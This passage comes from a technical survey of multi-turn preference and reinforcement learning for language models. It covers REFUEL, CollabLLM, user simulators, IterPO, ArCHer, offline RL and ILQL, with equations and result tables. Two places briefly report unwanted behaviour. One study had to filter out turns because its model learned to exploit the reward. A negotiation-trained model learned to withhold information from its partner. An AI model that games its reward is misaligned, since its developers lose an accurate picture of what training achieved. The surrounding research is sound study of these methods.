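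*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* restricts DPO to cases where the reply to each of the model's messages isn't random. The model writes code, a program runs it, and the output becomes the next message. The loss adds up log-ratios over the tokens the model wrote and leaves out the program's output, so the model isn't trained to imitate that output. With Gemma-1.1, a 7-billion-parameter Google model, accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.9% on the GSM8K school problems and from 46.1% to 51.2% on MATH, a harder set.

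For conversations with people, the same paper suggests training a value network to estimate how lucky each reply was and subtracting that estimate from the comparison. The paper leaves this to future work and acknowledges that it would make DPO less distinct from ordinary reinforcement learning. That is a drawback, because much of DPO's appeal was that it avoided a value network.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty instead. Ordinary DPO penalises the policy for choosing different responses from the reference policy in a given state. Their method, DMPO, penalises it for visiting different combinations of state and response. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time, with later turns discounted, that a policy spends in state s giving response a. The formal solution is then

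d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) · exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z.

Z is now one number for all states, so it cancels between two conversations once their rewards are normalised for length. The probabilities of the user's replies cancel too, because they are the same under both policies. What remains is DPO with a weight on each turn:

φ(t, T) = γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T),

where T is the number of turns and t counts from zero. For three turns and γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.43 and 0.14. Early turns always count most, and at γ = 0 only the first one counts.

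The weakness is that there may be no policy that can reach d*. In the earlier tutoring example, 80% of students understand explanation A. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for understanding, the formula gives a distribution of conversations in which about 92% of the students who hear A understand it. The model can choose A more often, but it can't choose how students react. Shi and colleagues concede that their loss is only an approximation in such environments. They also say that no loss function can rigorously optimise the objective there. That is too pessimistic about reinforcement learning in general, because random replies don't bias REINFORCE.

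DMPO's measured gains are small. The researchers tested it on a simulated shopping site and two text-based worlds, where a program supplies every reply. With deliberately noisy losing examples, DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, usually by 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO's scores fell quickly as the losing examples got longer, while DMPO's held up. This supports normalising for length, but the experiments didn't test how well DMPO works with human replies.

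### Two continuations from the same point

Gao and colleagues avoid the problem of luck by making two conversations identical up to the turn they want to train. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. The current policy talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The policy writes two different responses, y and y′, to the same history s.
3. Both conversations continue separately to the end, with the current policy writing the later responses.
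4. A reward model gives each finished conversation one score, R and R′.

Training then changes the policy to minimise

( (1/η) · [log(π(y|s)/π_old(y|s)) − log(π(y′|s)/π_old(y′|s))] − (R − R′) )².

The formula comes from the same exact solution that DPO uses, with the previous round's policy as the reference and Q in place of the reward: π(y|s) ∝ π_old(y|s) · exp(η · Q(s, y)). As in DPO, the unknown constant cancels between two responses to the same history, so the difference between their values of log(π/π_old), divided by η, should equal Q(s, y) − Q(s, y′).

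We cannot observe Q directly, but the final score R of a random continuation equals Q on average. The difference between two such scores, R − R′, therefore equals the difference in Q on average. A lucky reply raises a single R, but a squared-error fit estimates the average of its targets, so luck adds noise but no bias.

In the football example, let y be the clarifying question and y′ the direct answer. When the direct answer happens to meet a soccer fan, the difference is 0.95 − 1.0 = −0.05. When it meets someone who meant American football, the difference is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. The average is

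0.6 × (−0.05) + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.15,

which is the difference between the two Q-values, 0.95 and 0.8. The direct answer still wins 60% of the pairs, but REFUEL keeps the size of each difference, and the occasional large loss outweighs the frequent small gain. A single pair is a poor guide, however. REFUEL draws one pair per history and relies on the network to average over similar histories.

Unlike ArCHer and other methods with a turn-level critic, REFUEL trains only one network. Gao and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, it can match any policy whose conversations the training data cover. Part of its shortfall against such a policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, and the rest depends on regression errors and on how well the data cover that policy. The experiments with a simulated user ran for only two rounds, too few to rely on this guarantee,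 so the evidence for the method has to come from their results.

Those results separate the effect of the histories from the effect of looking ahead. REBEL, the team's earlier single-turn method, uses the same regression loss as REFUEL, so the REBEL and REFUEL models in the table below differ mainly in which histories and turns they were trained on. All the trained models started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred their conversations to the starting model's after each turn.

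| Method | Histories | Turns trained | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Recorded | Last | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | Recorded | Any | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| DPO | Model's own | Last | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | Recorded | Last | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
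| REBEL | Recorded | Any | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL | Model's own | Last | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL | Model's own | Any | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | – | – | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

With the regression loss, using the model's own histories instead of recorded ones raises the average by about 2.7 points. Training on every turn instead of only the last raises it by about the same amount, and doing both raises it by 5.1. Each single-turn figure comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so the combined gain is more certain than either separate gain. The pattern across turns also fits the explanation. Among the REBEL variants, last-turn training on recorded histories has the best result at the first turn, where there is no earlier response to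 get wrong, but it falls below 50% by the fourth.

Gao and colleagues say that their 8B model, trained with REFUEL, outperforms Llama 3.1 70B on long dialogues. It was ahead by 4.2 points at the fourth turn and 3.2 at the fifth, but well behind at the first two turns and on average. It was also tested with the same simulated user it had been trained with, which was Llama 3.1 70B itself.

In a second experiment, the users' questions came from existing datasets and did not depend on the model's responses. REFUEL again had the highest win rates, 82.8% on one dataset and 79.6% on the other, compared with 80.2% and 73.4% for last-turn REBEL on the model's own histories. Since these users couldn't react to the model, REFUEL's advantage did not come from getting more useful replies from them. Looking ahead from recorded histories had a win rate of only 34.4% on the second dataset, so a longer horizon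 does not make up for training on recorded histories instead of the model's own.

### Averaging over simulated futures

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each response by several possible continuations. A simulated user, who knows the goal of the conversation, replies to the response and the exchange runs on for a few turns. The response's multiturn-aware reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

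MR(response | history, goal) = E[R*(whole conversation | goal)].

This is the response's Q-value, with all the reward given at the end of the conversation. R* is the sum of task success, a penalty for the number of tokens, and another model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. Wu and colleagues then train on these values with PPO or DPO.

Averaging before ranking makes luck less of a problem than it is in DPO on pairs of conversations. With one future for each response, the direct answer to the football question outranks the clarifying question 60% of the time. With three, the direct answer outranks it only if all three simulated users meant soccer, which happens 22% of the time.

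Wu and colleagues trained an 8B Llama 3.1 model to help simulated users edit documents, write code and solve mathematics problems. The prompted model below is the original model, instructed to ask clarifying questions.

| Model | Document similarity to target (BLEU) | Code passing tests | Math accuracy | Interactivity, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
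| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The headline claim of 18.5% better task performance is a relative figure. The absolute gains over the prompted model are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. The largest improvement is in interactivity, which a model judge rates and the training reward includes.

The best evidence that the horizon matters comes from a document-editing test. Wu and colleagues trained one version of their model on the same combination of task success, efficiency and interactivity, but scored only the immediate response, without simulating later turns. Versions trained with rewards that covered one to three simulated future turns produced better documents in shorter conversations and were more interactive. Two turns gave the best balance between performance and computation.

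The model learned to ask questions somewhat too often. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the unambiguous ones, up from 10%.

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three models, over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Among its users, 57% rated their document in the top band, compared with 39% of the original model's users. People using the prompted model took longest and complained that it kept asking the same questions, so the benefit came from asking at the right times as well as asking more.

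This is better evidence than a model judge's verdict, but the study did not include the version trained on immediate rewards, so it shows only that people prefer the fully trained model to an untrained one. The evidence that looking ahead caused the improvement still comes from simulated users.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

MTPO, REFUEL and CollabLLM all need a source of user messages for the conversations they generate during training. Hiring people to write these messages would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually instruct a language model to play the user. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) go further and have the model they are training play every participant in a conversation.

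Their method gives each participant one reward at the end, estimates an advantage for each turn, and divides that advantage among the turn's tokens. In negotiations and other social scenarios, the trained 7B model did better than one trained with a reward for each utterance. But GPT-5 supplied the scores in training and testing. The researchers also had to filter out low-quality turns because the model had learned to exploit the reward.

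According to the essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, the CollabLLM team found that real people wrote shorter, more fragmented sentences than the team's simulated user, changed direction unexpectedly and showed more emotion. A simulator that lacks these habits reintroduces covariate shift, now in the user's messages.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how much the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. They trained copies of the same 3B assistant with the same algorithm and judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14B model instructed to act like a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the instructed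 simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%.

The first assistant's rewards rose steadily during training, so there was no sign in the simulation that the gains would not carry over. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the role-player's replies, which vary so little that the assistant sees only a narrow range of conversations. Starting from real opening messages and giving the role-player personas, such as an impatient user, improved results on an automated benchmark but did not close the gap. Using a larger model as the role-player barely helped, while a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant. The difference was greatest in creative writing and negligible in mathematics and coding, where success depends less on the exchange with the user.

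The automated benchmark also overstated the benefit. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one 68.4% of the time on the benchmark, more than twice the margin people gave it.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks. They combined six measures of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into a similarity index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, also calls simulated users unreliable proxies for people.

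The simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated its human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. The benchmark's reward, which checks whether the final database is correct, had little relation to how people rated the service. Replacing model judges with a program that checks the result therefore does not guarantee that training will improve what users care about.

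Fine-tuning on human text did not solve the problem in this study. UserLM-8B, which also learned from real users' messages, scored only 62.0, below most of the general-purpose models. This is in tension with the result from Suh and colleagues, who used a similar method. However, the people on τ-bench were acting out a customer's instructions, which differs from ordinary chatbot use and may suit models that follow instructions well. Zhou and colleagues also test whether a simulator resembles people, whereas Suh and colleagues test whether training with it produces an assistant that people prefer, which is more relevant for choosing a training partner.

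A model's rating of a simulator is a poor substitute for either test. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a model judge gave simulated users an average score of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772. The paper attributes the gap largely to the simulated conversations being longer and more talkative, and warns against concluding that the simulated users were more human.

These findings mean that a win rate measured with a simulated user is weak evidence about real conversations, especially when training used the same simulator. Training with a simulator can still help real people, though. CollabLLM was trained with a role-playing simulator and improved people's experience of writing documents. For developers who can't run a human study, Suh and colleagues propose testing the assistant with a simulator that wasn't used to train it. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when tested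 with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the role-playing ones.

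## Can a long conversation be split into single-response problems?

Training on whole conversations usually requires a simulated user, and simulated users differ from real ones. *Iterative Policy Optimization* instead uses records of a deployed chatbot's real conversations and their outcomes to train a network that predicts how a conversation will turn out after a given response. That network becomes the reward model in ordinary single-response training.

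### How the reduction works

The method, IterPO, repeats four steps:

1. Deploy the current policy and record complete conversations and their outcomes, such as whether a customer's problem was solved.
2. Label each of the model's responses with the return that followed it.
3. Train a network to predict this return from the conversation so far and the response. The network estimates the current policy's Q-function at the turn level.
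4. Sample several new responses to each recorded history, score them with the network, and train the policy on the scores with GRPO.

Step 3 trains a reward model on numerical targets instead of comparisons. In step 4, nobody has to reply to the new responses, because the network predicts what would follow. The cycle suits a company that tests a model on users for days or weeks and retrains it before the next release.

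GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same history, so the network can score all of them too high without harm. IterPO also avoids double-counting expected success because it never adds Q-values across turns.

### Why better single responses make better conversations

The Q-function in step 3 assumes that the old policy will write the rest of the conversation, but training changes the later responses too. A classical result, the policy improvement theorem, shows that this does no harm. Write V_old, Q_old and A_old for the old policy's value, Q-function and advantage. Suppose that in every state s the new policy's responses are at least as good on average by the old policy's standard:

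E[Q_old(s, a)] ≥ V_old(s), with a drawn from the new policy.

Then V_new(s) ≥ V_old(s) in every state.

The proof uses an identity called the performance difference lemma. The old advantage of a response is

A_old(s_t, a_t) = E[r_t + γ·V_old(s_{t+1})] − V_old(s_t).

Let the new policy hold a conversation, and add up these advantages with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. Each V_old(s_{t+1}) cancels against the same term in the next advantage. On average, this leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start:

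V_new(s₀) − V_old(s₀) = E[Σ_t γ^t · A_old(s_t, a_t)].

By assumption, the new policy's average advantage is at least zero in every state, so the sum can't be negative. This holds even when user replies are random, because the average already includes them.

### The football question over two rounds

Suppose the question about the highest-paid football player now goes to a model that often handles clarifications badly. Answering at once is still worth 0.8. If the model asks which sport the user means, it uses the reply half the time, for an outcome of 0.95, and ignores it half the time, for an outcome of 0.45, so asking is worth only 0.7. If the model asks in half of its conversations, its value is 0.75.

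In the first round, Q is 0.7 for asking and 0.8 for answering, so training makes the model ask less. This is right for the model as it stands. The same round also trains the response that follows a clarification, where using the user's reply scores 0.95 and ignoring it scores 0.45. Suppose the new policy asks only 10% of the time but always uses the reply. Its value is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.815.

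The lemma gives the same gain of 0.065. The first response contributes 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the response after the clarification contributes 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

In the second round, asking the question leads to a value of 0.95 in the new conversations, so training favours asking, and the policy's value can rise towards that level. A single round could not have achieved this, because the first Q-function valued the question according to what the old model did with the reply. One round would be enough with Q*, which assumes the best possible continuation. But estimating Q* requires finding the best response to every later message, which is the problem that training is supposed to solve.

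### What the records have to contain

The second round works only if the model still sometimes asks clarifying questions. If it asks one in 10% of conversations, 400 conversations contain about 40. If the first round had eliminated these questions, the new records would contain none, and the network would have to extrapolate their value from other kinds of response. The policy could then stay at 0.8 indefinitely.

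*Iterative Policy Optimization* suggests collecting more varied data by prompting the model to vary its tone, length or use of emoji at random. But the varied policy also writes the later responses, so the returns no longer measure the current policy. A developer could avoid this by varying one response, having the current policy write the rest, and using only the return from that response onwards. Gao and colleagues do something similar when they continue two responses from the same point.

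The choice of training target also matters. IterPO uses Monte Carlo targets, which are the returns that actually occurred. These are correct on average for the policy that produced the conversations, but they are noisy. If asking succeeds 70% of the time and answering 80%, it takes about 150 conversations of each kind before the expected gap is twice its standard error. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead uses the target r + γ·V(s′), which replaces everything after the user's next message with the network's own estimate. Monte Carlo and TD targets again correspond to λ = 1 and λ = 0, but now across turns.

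TD learning can also learn more from old conversations. The first batch of football conversations shows that using the user's reply leads to a value of 0.95. If the new policy always uses the reply, a critic can set V(s′) to 0.95 after a clarification and raise the value of asking without new data. A Monte Carlo estimate of the value of asking from the same batch stays at 0.7. However, with TD learning, any error in V(s′) spreads to earlier turns. IterPO uses Monte Carlo because its conversations are short and TD learning with language models takes a lot of compute and can be unstable.

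Neither kind of estimate is exact, and the theorem weakens accordingly. Let ε be the largest error in the estimated Q-values and δ the amount by which training falls short of the best policy for those estimates. Without a KL penalty, which the experiments left out, a round can lower the policy's value by as much as

(δ + 2ε)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, prediction errors of just 0.02 could reduce the return by 0.4 in an endless conversation, or by about 0.14 in one with four model responses. This is a worst case, but GRPO searches for responses with high predicted values, and some of those predictions will be too high. Deploying the new policy corrects such errors, since the next batch of conversations shows what those responses actually lead to.

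### Results in sales and negotiation

The method's first version, from November 2025, used PPO and had no experiments. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, used GRPO and reported that the method worked in simulated conversations between sales agents and customers.

The latest revision tests it on six negotiation games. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model bargains with an untrained copy of itself over, for example, the price of an item on Craigslist or the terms of a job. The experiment ran for four rounds of 400 conversations each. The trained model is rewarded only when the two reach a deal, and the reward depends on how good the deal is for that model. With a discount of γ = 0.9 per turn, the reward is worth less the longer the deal takes. The table shows each method's average discounted return on new scenarios,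 taken from its best round.

| Game | Untrained | Myopic version (γ = 0) | KTO | ArCHer | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist sale | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum (splitting money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal (dividing items) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
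| Alliance (a joint project) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single examples marked good or bad. Here, every message was marked good if its conversation ended in a deal and bad if it did not.

IterPO did best in five of the six games. The most informative comparison is with the myopic version, which differs only in γ. IterPO's lead over that version is clear in Alliance and about two standard errors in Deal or No Deal. In the other four games, the lead is below 1.5 standard errors or absent. Each figure averages only three runs.

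The myopic version is also a poor stand-in for ordinary preference training. At γ = 0, every response that does not immediately produce a deal has a target of zero, so the model learns nothing about which opening messages are good. In ordinary preference training, human raters would have opinions about those messages. The myopic version still beat the untrained model in all six games, probably because it learned to close deals quickly, which the discounted measure rewards.

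IterPO also shortened the conversations, but this does not explain the whole gain, because undiscounted rewards rose in all six games. In one Deal or No Deal scenario, the untrained model and its partner spent 11 turns recalculating scores and never agreed. After four rounds of training, the model used what its partner had said about its priorities to propose a split immediately. It gave up a hat that was worthless to it, and each side scored 8 of a possible 10 points. The trained model also revealed how much it valued the items in 57% of games, down from 71%. Withholding this information is useful when negotiating, but it is a less welcome habit in an assistant.

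The returns did not improve steadily, although the theorem predicts that they would with exact Q-values. In Alliance, IterPO's return on new scenarios peaked at 0.65 but was 0.51 after the fourth round. A smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters almost never reached a deal in CaSiNo, and IterPO raised its return only from 0.02 to 0.06. The IterPO team warns that the method needs some initial successes to learn from. This can't be the full explanation, since KTO reached 0.23 from the same starting point.

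Language models played all the negotiating partners, so these experiments do not test whether the method can learn from real users, which is its main attraction.

### ArCHer: learning values while the policy changes

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, also placed a turn-level critic above a token-level policy. It trained the critic with TD learning on all the conversations collected so far, including those from older versions of the policy. One part of the critic, Q, learns to match r + γ·V(s′), and the other, V, learns to match the average Q of responses freshly sampled from the current policy. This sampling keeps the values up to date when the conversations are old. The policy then trains with REINFORCE, using Q − V as the reward for each complete response.

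TD learning passes a reward back through fewer steps when each step is a turn rather than a token. In a game of 20 questions with 64 tokens each, the final reward must pass back through 20 turns instead of 1,280 tokens. Zhou and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the mean squared error of the estimated advantages. The bound is γ·√L times as large for a token-level critic as for a turn-level one, where γ is the discount factor and L is the maximum number of tokens in a response. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is 7.6.

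ArCHer was tested on a murder-mystery text game, two guessing games and a simulated shopping site, mostly with GPT-2, a small model even at the time. In Twenty Questions, one of the guessing games, the model must identify a word from a list of 157 and loses a point for every question before it succeeds. ArCHer reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. The headline claim that ArCHer is about 100 times as sample-efficient is based on this result.

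The figure comes from one task and a low target, since a model that scores −17 still uses most of its questions. It also reflects that PPO discards old conversations and needed at least 1,024 new ones for each stable update. The final results are better evidence for ArCHer, which beat the other training methods on every task except the murder mystery, where it tied with the best of them. On the shopping site, the trained GPT-2 also beat GPT-3.5 with expert-written prompts.

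ArCHer needs several precautions to keep training stable. Zhou and colleagues train two copies of the critic and use the lower estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. They compute the training targets with slowly updated copies of the networks. Training became unstable when they stored only the latest 48 conversations. When they replaced TD learning with Monte Carlo estimates, the model learned faster at first but then stopped improving reliably. However, the conversations in that test came from the three latest policies, and Monte Carlo returns are correct only for the policy that produced them. The result therefore doesn't count against using Monte Carlo returns on a fresh batch, as IterPO does.

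In a further experiment without fresh conversations, the policy maximised values that a critic had learned from a fixed dataset, with nothing to keep it close to the data. Its score in Twenty Questions fell to −20, the worst possible, while plain imitation of the same data scored −16.8. The critic's errors on unfamiliar responses outweighed the benefit of accounting for later turns.

The negotiation results are weak evidence about which method is better. The IterPO experiments used a version of ArCHer designed for fixed datasets, whose scores depended heavily on the critic's network. In CaSiNo, ArCHer scored 0.53 with its original critic and 0.40 with one built like IterPO's.

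### What the score has to predict

In both methods, the algorithm that updates the policy treats each response as a one-step problem, and only the score accounts for later turns. A one-step algorithm can therefore solve a sequential problem if the score it maximises is a long-run value. Much of the dispute about myopic training is thus about what the reward model predicts. If raters judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, an ordinary reward model already predicts the optimal advantage.

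Such a reward model scores the football question higher from the start, even if the language model never learns to use the reply. IterPO's Q-function scores it higher only once asking has led to better outcomes in the recorded conversations.

Preferences can also supply the long-run score. *SWEET-RL* (2025) uses comparisons between whole interactions to train a turn-level advantage function with the Bradley–Terry formula. During training, its critic has access to information that the policy lacks. The method raised success and win rates by 6 percentage points over other leading methods on programming and web-design tasks. Lucky replies can bias these comparisons, as they do when DPO is applied to whole conversations.

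Another option is to turn each step of a longer task into a single-turn problem and derive its reward from an expert's recorded solution, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*. The model then doesn't need to learn long-run values, but somebody must already have solved the task.

Sometimes the immediate reward is enough. *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* argues that this is true when a model revises code after seeing test results, because the model can get from any faulty program to a correct one in a single turn. If every response leaves the model with equally good prospects, V(s′) is always the same, so ranking responses by r + γ·V(s′) gives the same order as ranking them by r. Conversations with people meet this condition less often, since a user who has acted on bad advice, for example, may not be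 able to undo it.

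## How does offline reinforcement learning use recorded conversations?

Offline reinforcement learning trains a model on one fixed set of recorded conversations, whereas IterPO needs a fresh batch of real conversations after every round of training. Developers deploy the model only after offline training ends. The recordings may come from human staff, an older model or several sources at once. The aim is to learn a policy that performs better than the sources of those recordings.

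*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists dialogue among the problems that suit this approach. Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error. For a chatbot, that would mean talking with live customers, and holding enough conversations for training may be too expensive. But a business that wants to automate some of its staff's work can record the conversations they are already having. These recordings contain real people's replies, so training needs no simulated user.

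### Combining parts of different conversations

A developer could also simply fine-tune a model to imitate the successful conversations. Levine argues that value functions can do better, and gives the example of a technical-support team in which one expert is friendly but weak on repairs and another is good at repairs but less charming.

Suppose a friendly chat calms an upset customer 80% of the time. The technical expert's repair works 90% of the time with a calm customer, who follows instructions patiently, and 30% of the time with an upset one. The best approach to an upset customer is to chat first and then use the technical expert's repair, which succeeds with probability

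0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Going straight to the repair succeeds only 30% of the time. Suppose, though, that neither expert ever combines the two, and the recordings look like this:

| Expert | Customers | What the expert does | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 100 upset | Chats, which calms 80 of them, then tries a repair that works 10% of the time | 10 |
| Technical | 100 upset | Starts the repair at once | 30 |
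| Technical | 20 calm | Starts the repair at once | 18 |

Of the 40 successful conversations with upset customers, 30 began with the repair. A model that imitates only these successes will go straight to the repair 75% of the time. Even if it always followed a chat with the better repair, it would solve 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.78 = 42% of problems. Keeping only the successes throws away every conversation in which the friendly expert calmed the customer and then failed at the repair, and those conversations contain most of the evidence that chatting works.

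Averaging final outcomes also fails, because only 10% of the conversations that began with a chat ended in success. A value function trained with temporal-difference learning can instead estimate the chat's value from the state it leads to. The 20 calm customers show that a calm customer has a value of 0.9 with the right repair, so the chat has a value of 0.78, even though no recorded conversation included both the chat and the right repair. Researchers call combining steps from different conversations in this way "stitching".

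Stitching works only if the network represents a customer who has just calmed down similarly to one who was calm from the start, even though their transcripts share no sentences. Levine expects pretrained language models to help, since a person's mood helps predict what they will type next. By late 2022, Levine and colleagues had applied offline methods to tens of thousands of interactions, but some tasks have only a handful of recorded dialogues.

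The two kinds of customer may also differ in ways the transcript doesn't reveal. People who arrive calm may have simpler problems, and if so, the 90% success rate won't apply to someone who was upset a minute ago. Levine describes good moods as "correlated with task success", which doesn't rule this out. A trial with upset customers could show whether the rate applies to them, which the recordings alone can't do.

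### DPO is offline too

Basic DPO also works offline, but it usually trains on pairs of responses to a single prompt, with nothing after them. Without a later state whose value it could pass back, it can't stitch together parts of different conversations.

Training with DPO on pairs of whole conversations would not solve this. Suppose an annotator compares the friendly expert's conversation with one upset customer and the technical expert's with another. Only the technical expert succeeds in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of such pairs, and only the friendly expert in 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. The technical expert therefore wins 79% of the pairs with different outcomes. DPO would make the model chat less, because it compares complete conversations and so penalizes the chat as well as the bad repair that followed.

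### Why untried responses look too good

To find the best behaviour instead of the average behaviour in the recordings, Q-learning uses the target

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over every possible next action a′. Most of these actions appear in no recording, so nothing corrects the network's guesses about them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the maximum can pick an action that the data never contain, merely because its estimate happens to be high.

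Language makes this worse because there are so many actions to choose from. Suppose every next token has a true value of 0.4, and the network's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 20 estimates will typically be about 0.59. With 20,000 tokens, the highest will be about 0.8, twice the true value. That inflated estimate then becomes the target for the previous step, so the error spreads backwards through the conversation.

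In online learning this optimism is useful, because the model tries the overrated action and learns what it is really worth. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline learning calls for the opposite attitude, pessimism, since no trial will expose the mistake. A pessimistic method subtracts a penalty Γ that is larger where the data are thin:

Q_pess(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Γ(s, a).

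For example, suppose the penalty is 0.5/√n, where n is the number of times the response appears. A response with an estimate of 0.6 and 400 appearances then has a value of 0.575, while one with an estimate of 0.7 and only 4 appearances has a value of 0.45. The drawback is that the policy will also avoid good responses that are rare.

Pessimism about actions does not fully protect the model from unfamiliar situations. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with imitation, where mistakes can compound even when every recorded state comes with the best action. If the model errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones, its expected number of mistakes over H steps can grow as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to states it never trained on. If someone could label the states that the model itself reaches, the bound would grow only as Hε. With ε = 1% and H = 10, H²ε is 1 and Hε is 0.1.

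### Early dialogue systems

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) encountered overestimation when training on conversations with real users in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. They had people chat with a range of dialogue models, collected about 45,000 pairs of messages, and computed rewards from signals such as laughter and positive sentiment. Plain Q-learning on these recordings produced phrases that were not in the data, such as "where did you say to me?"

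Their main remedy was KL control, the same kind of penalty used in RLHF, with a pretrained language model as the reference policy. Here the penalty guards against errors in Q by keeping the policy close to text like that in the recordings. They also made the targets pessimistic by running the Q-network several times with random parts switched off and taking the lowest estimate.

Eighty people then rated the resulting chatbots on five scales with a combined maximum of 35. Plain Q-learning scored 8.7 and the better version with KL control scored 12.2, but the language model they had started from scored 16.0. The KL-control chatbots had learned to increase their reward, since they drew more positive sentiment and laughter from users than the starting model did. They also repeated themselves more, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to the small dataset.

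*CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that plays the seller in negotiations over Craigslist advertisements. A fine-tuned GPT-2 proposes five messages, and the Q-function scores them together with possible prices. The maximum in the training target is restricted to such proposals, so the Q-function rarely has to score strange text during training.

Against five automated buyers, three versions of CHAI closed between 80% and 89% of sales, compared with 33% for the language model alone. Average revenue, counting failed sales as zero, was 65% to 67% of the list price, compared with 21%. Two of the versions added further pessimism or regularisation but did about as well as the simplest one, so most of the improvement probably came from limiting the candidates. The best earlier system earned similar revenue, but its designers had to define the possible negotiation moves by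 hand. Sixteen people also rated CHAI's conversations higher than the language model's, at 15.8 out of 20 compared with 12.8.

### Implicit Language Q-Learning

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, avoid asking about unrecorded actions when they compute training targets. Their method, ILQL, works at the token level. It begins with a version of the Q-learning target that allows only actions found in the data:

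Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ that the recorded policy might take in s′.

Checking which actions qualify would be difficult, so ILQL trains a second output, V, to approximate this restricted maximum. Q then learns to match r + γ·V(s′). For each recorded action, let u = Q(s, a) − V(s). V is trained to minimise the expectile loss

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²,

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V is the average Q of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, setting V too low costs nine times as much as setting it too high by the same amount, so V moves towards the best recorded action.

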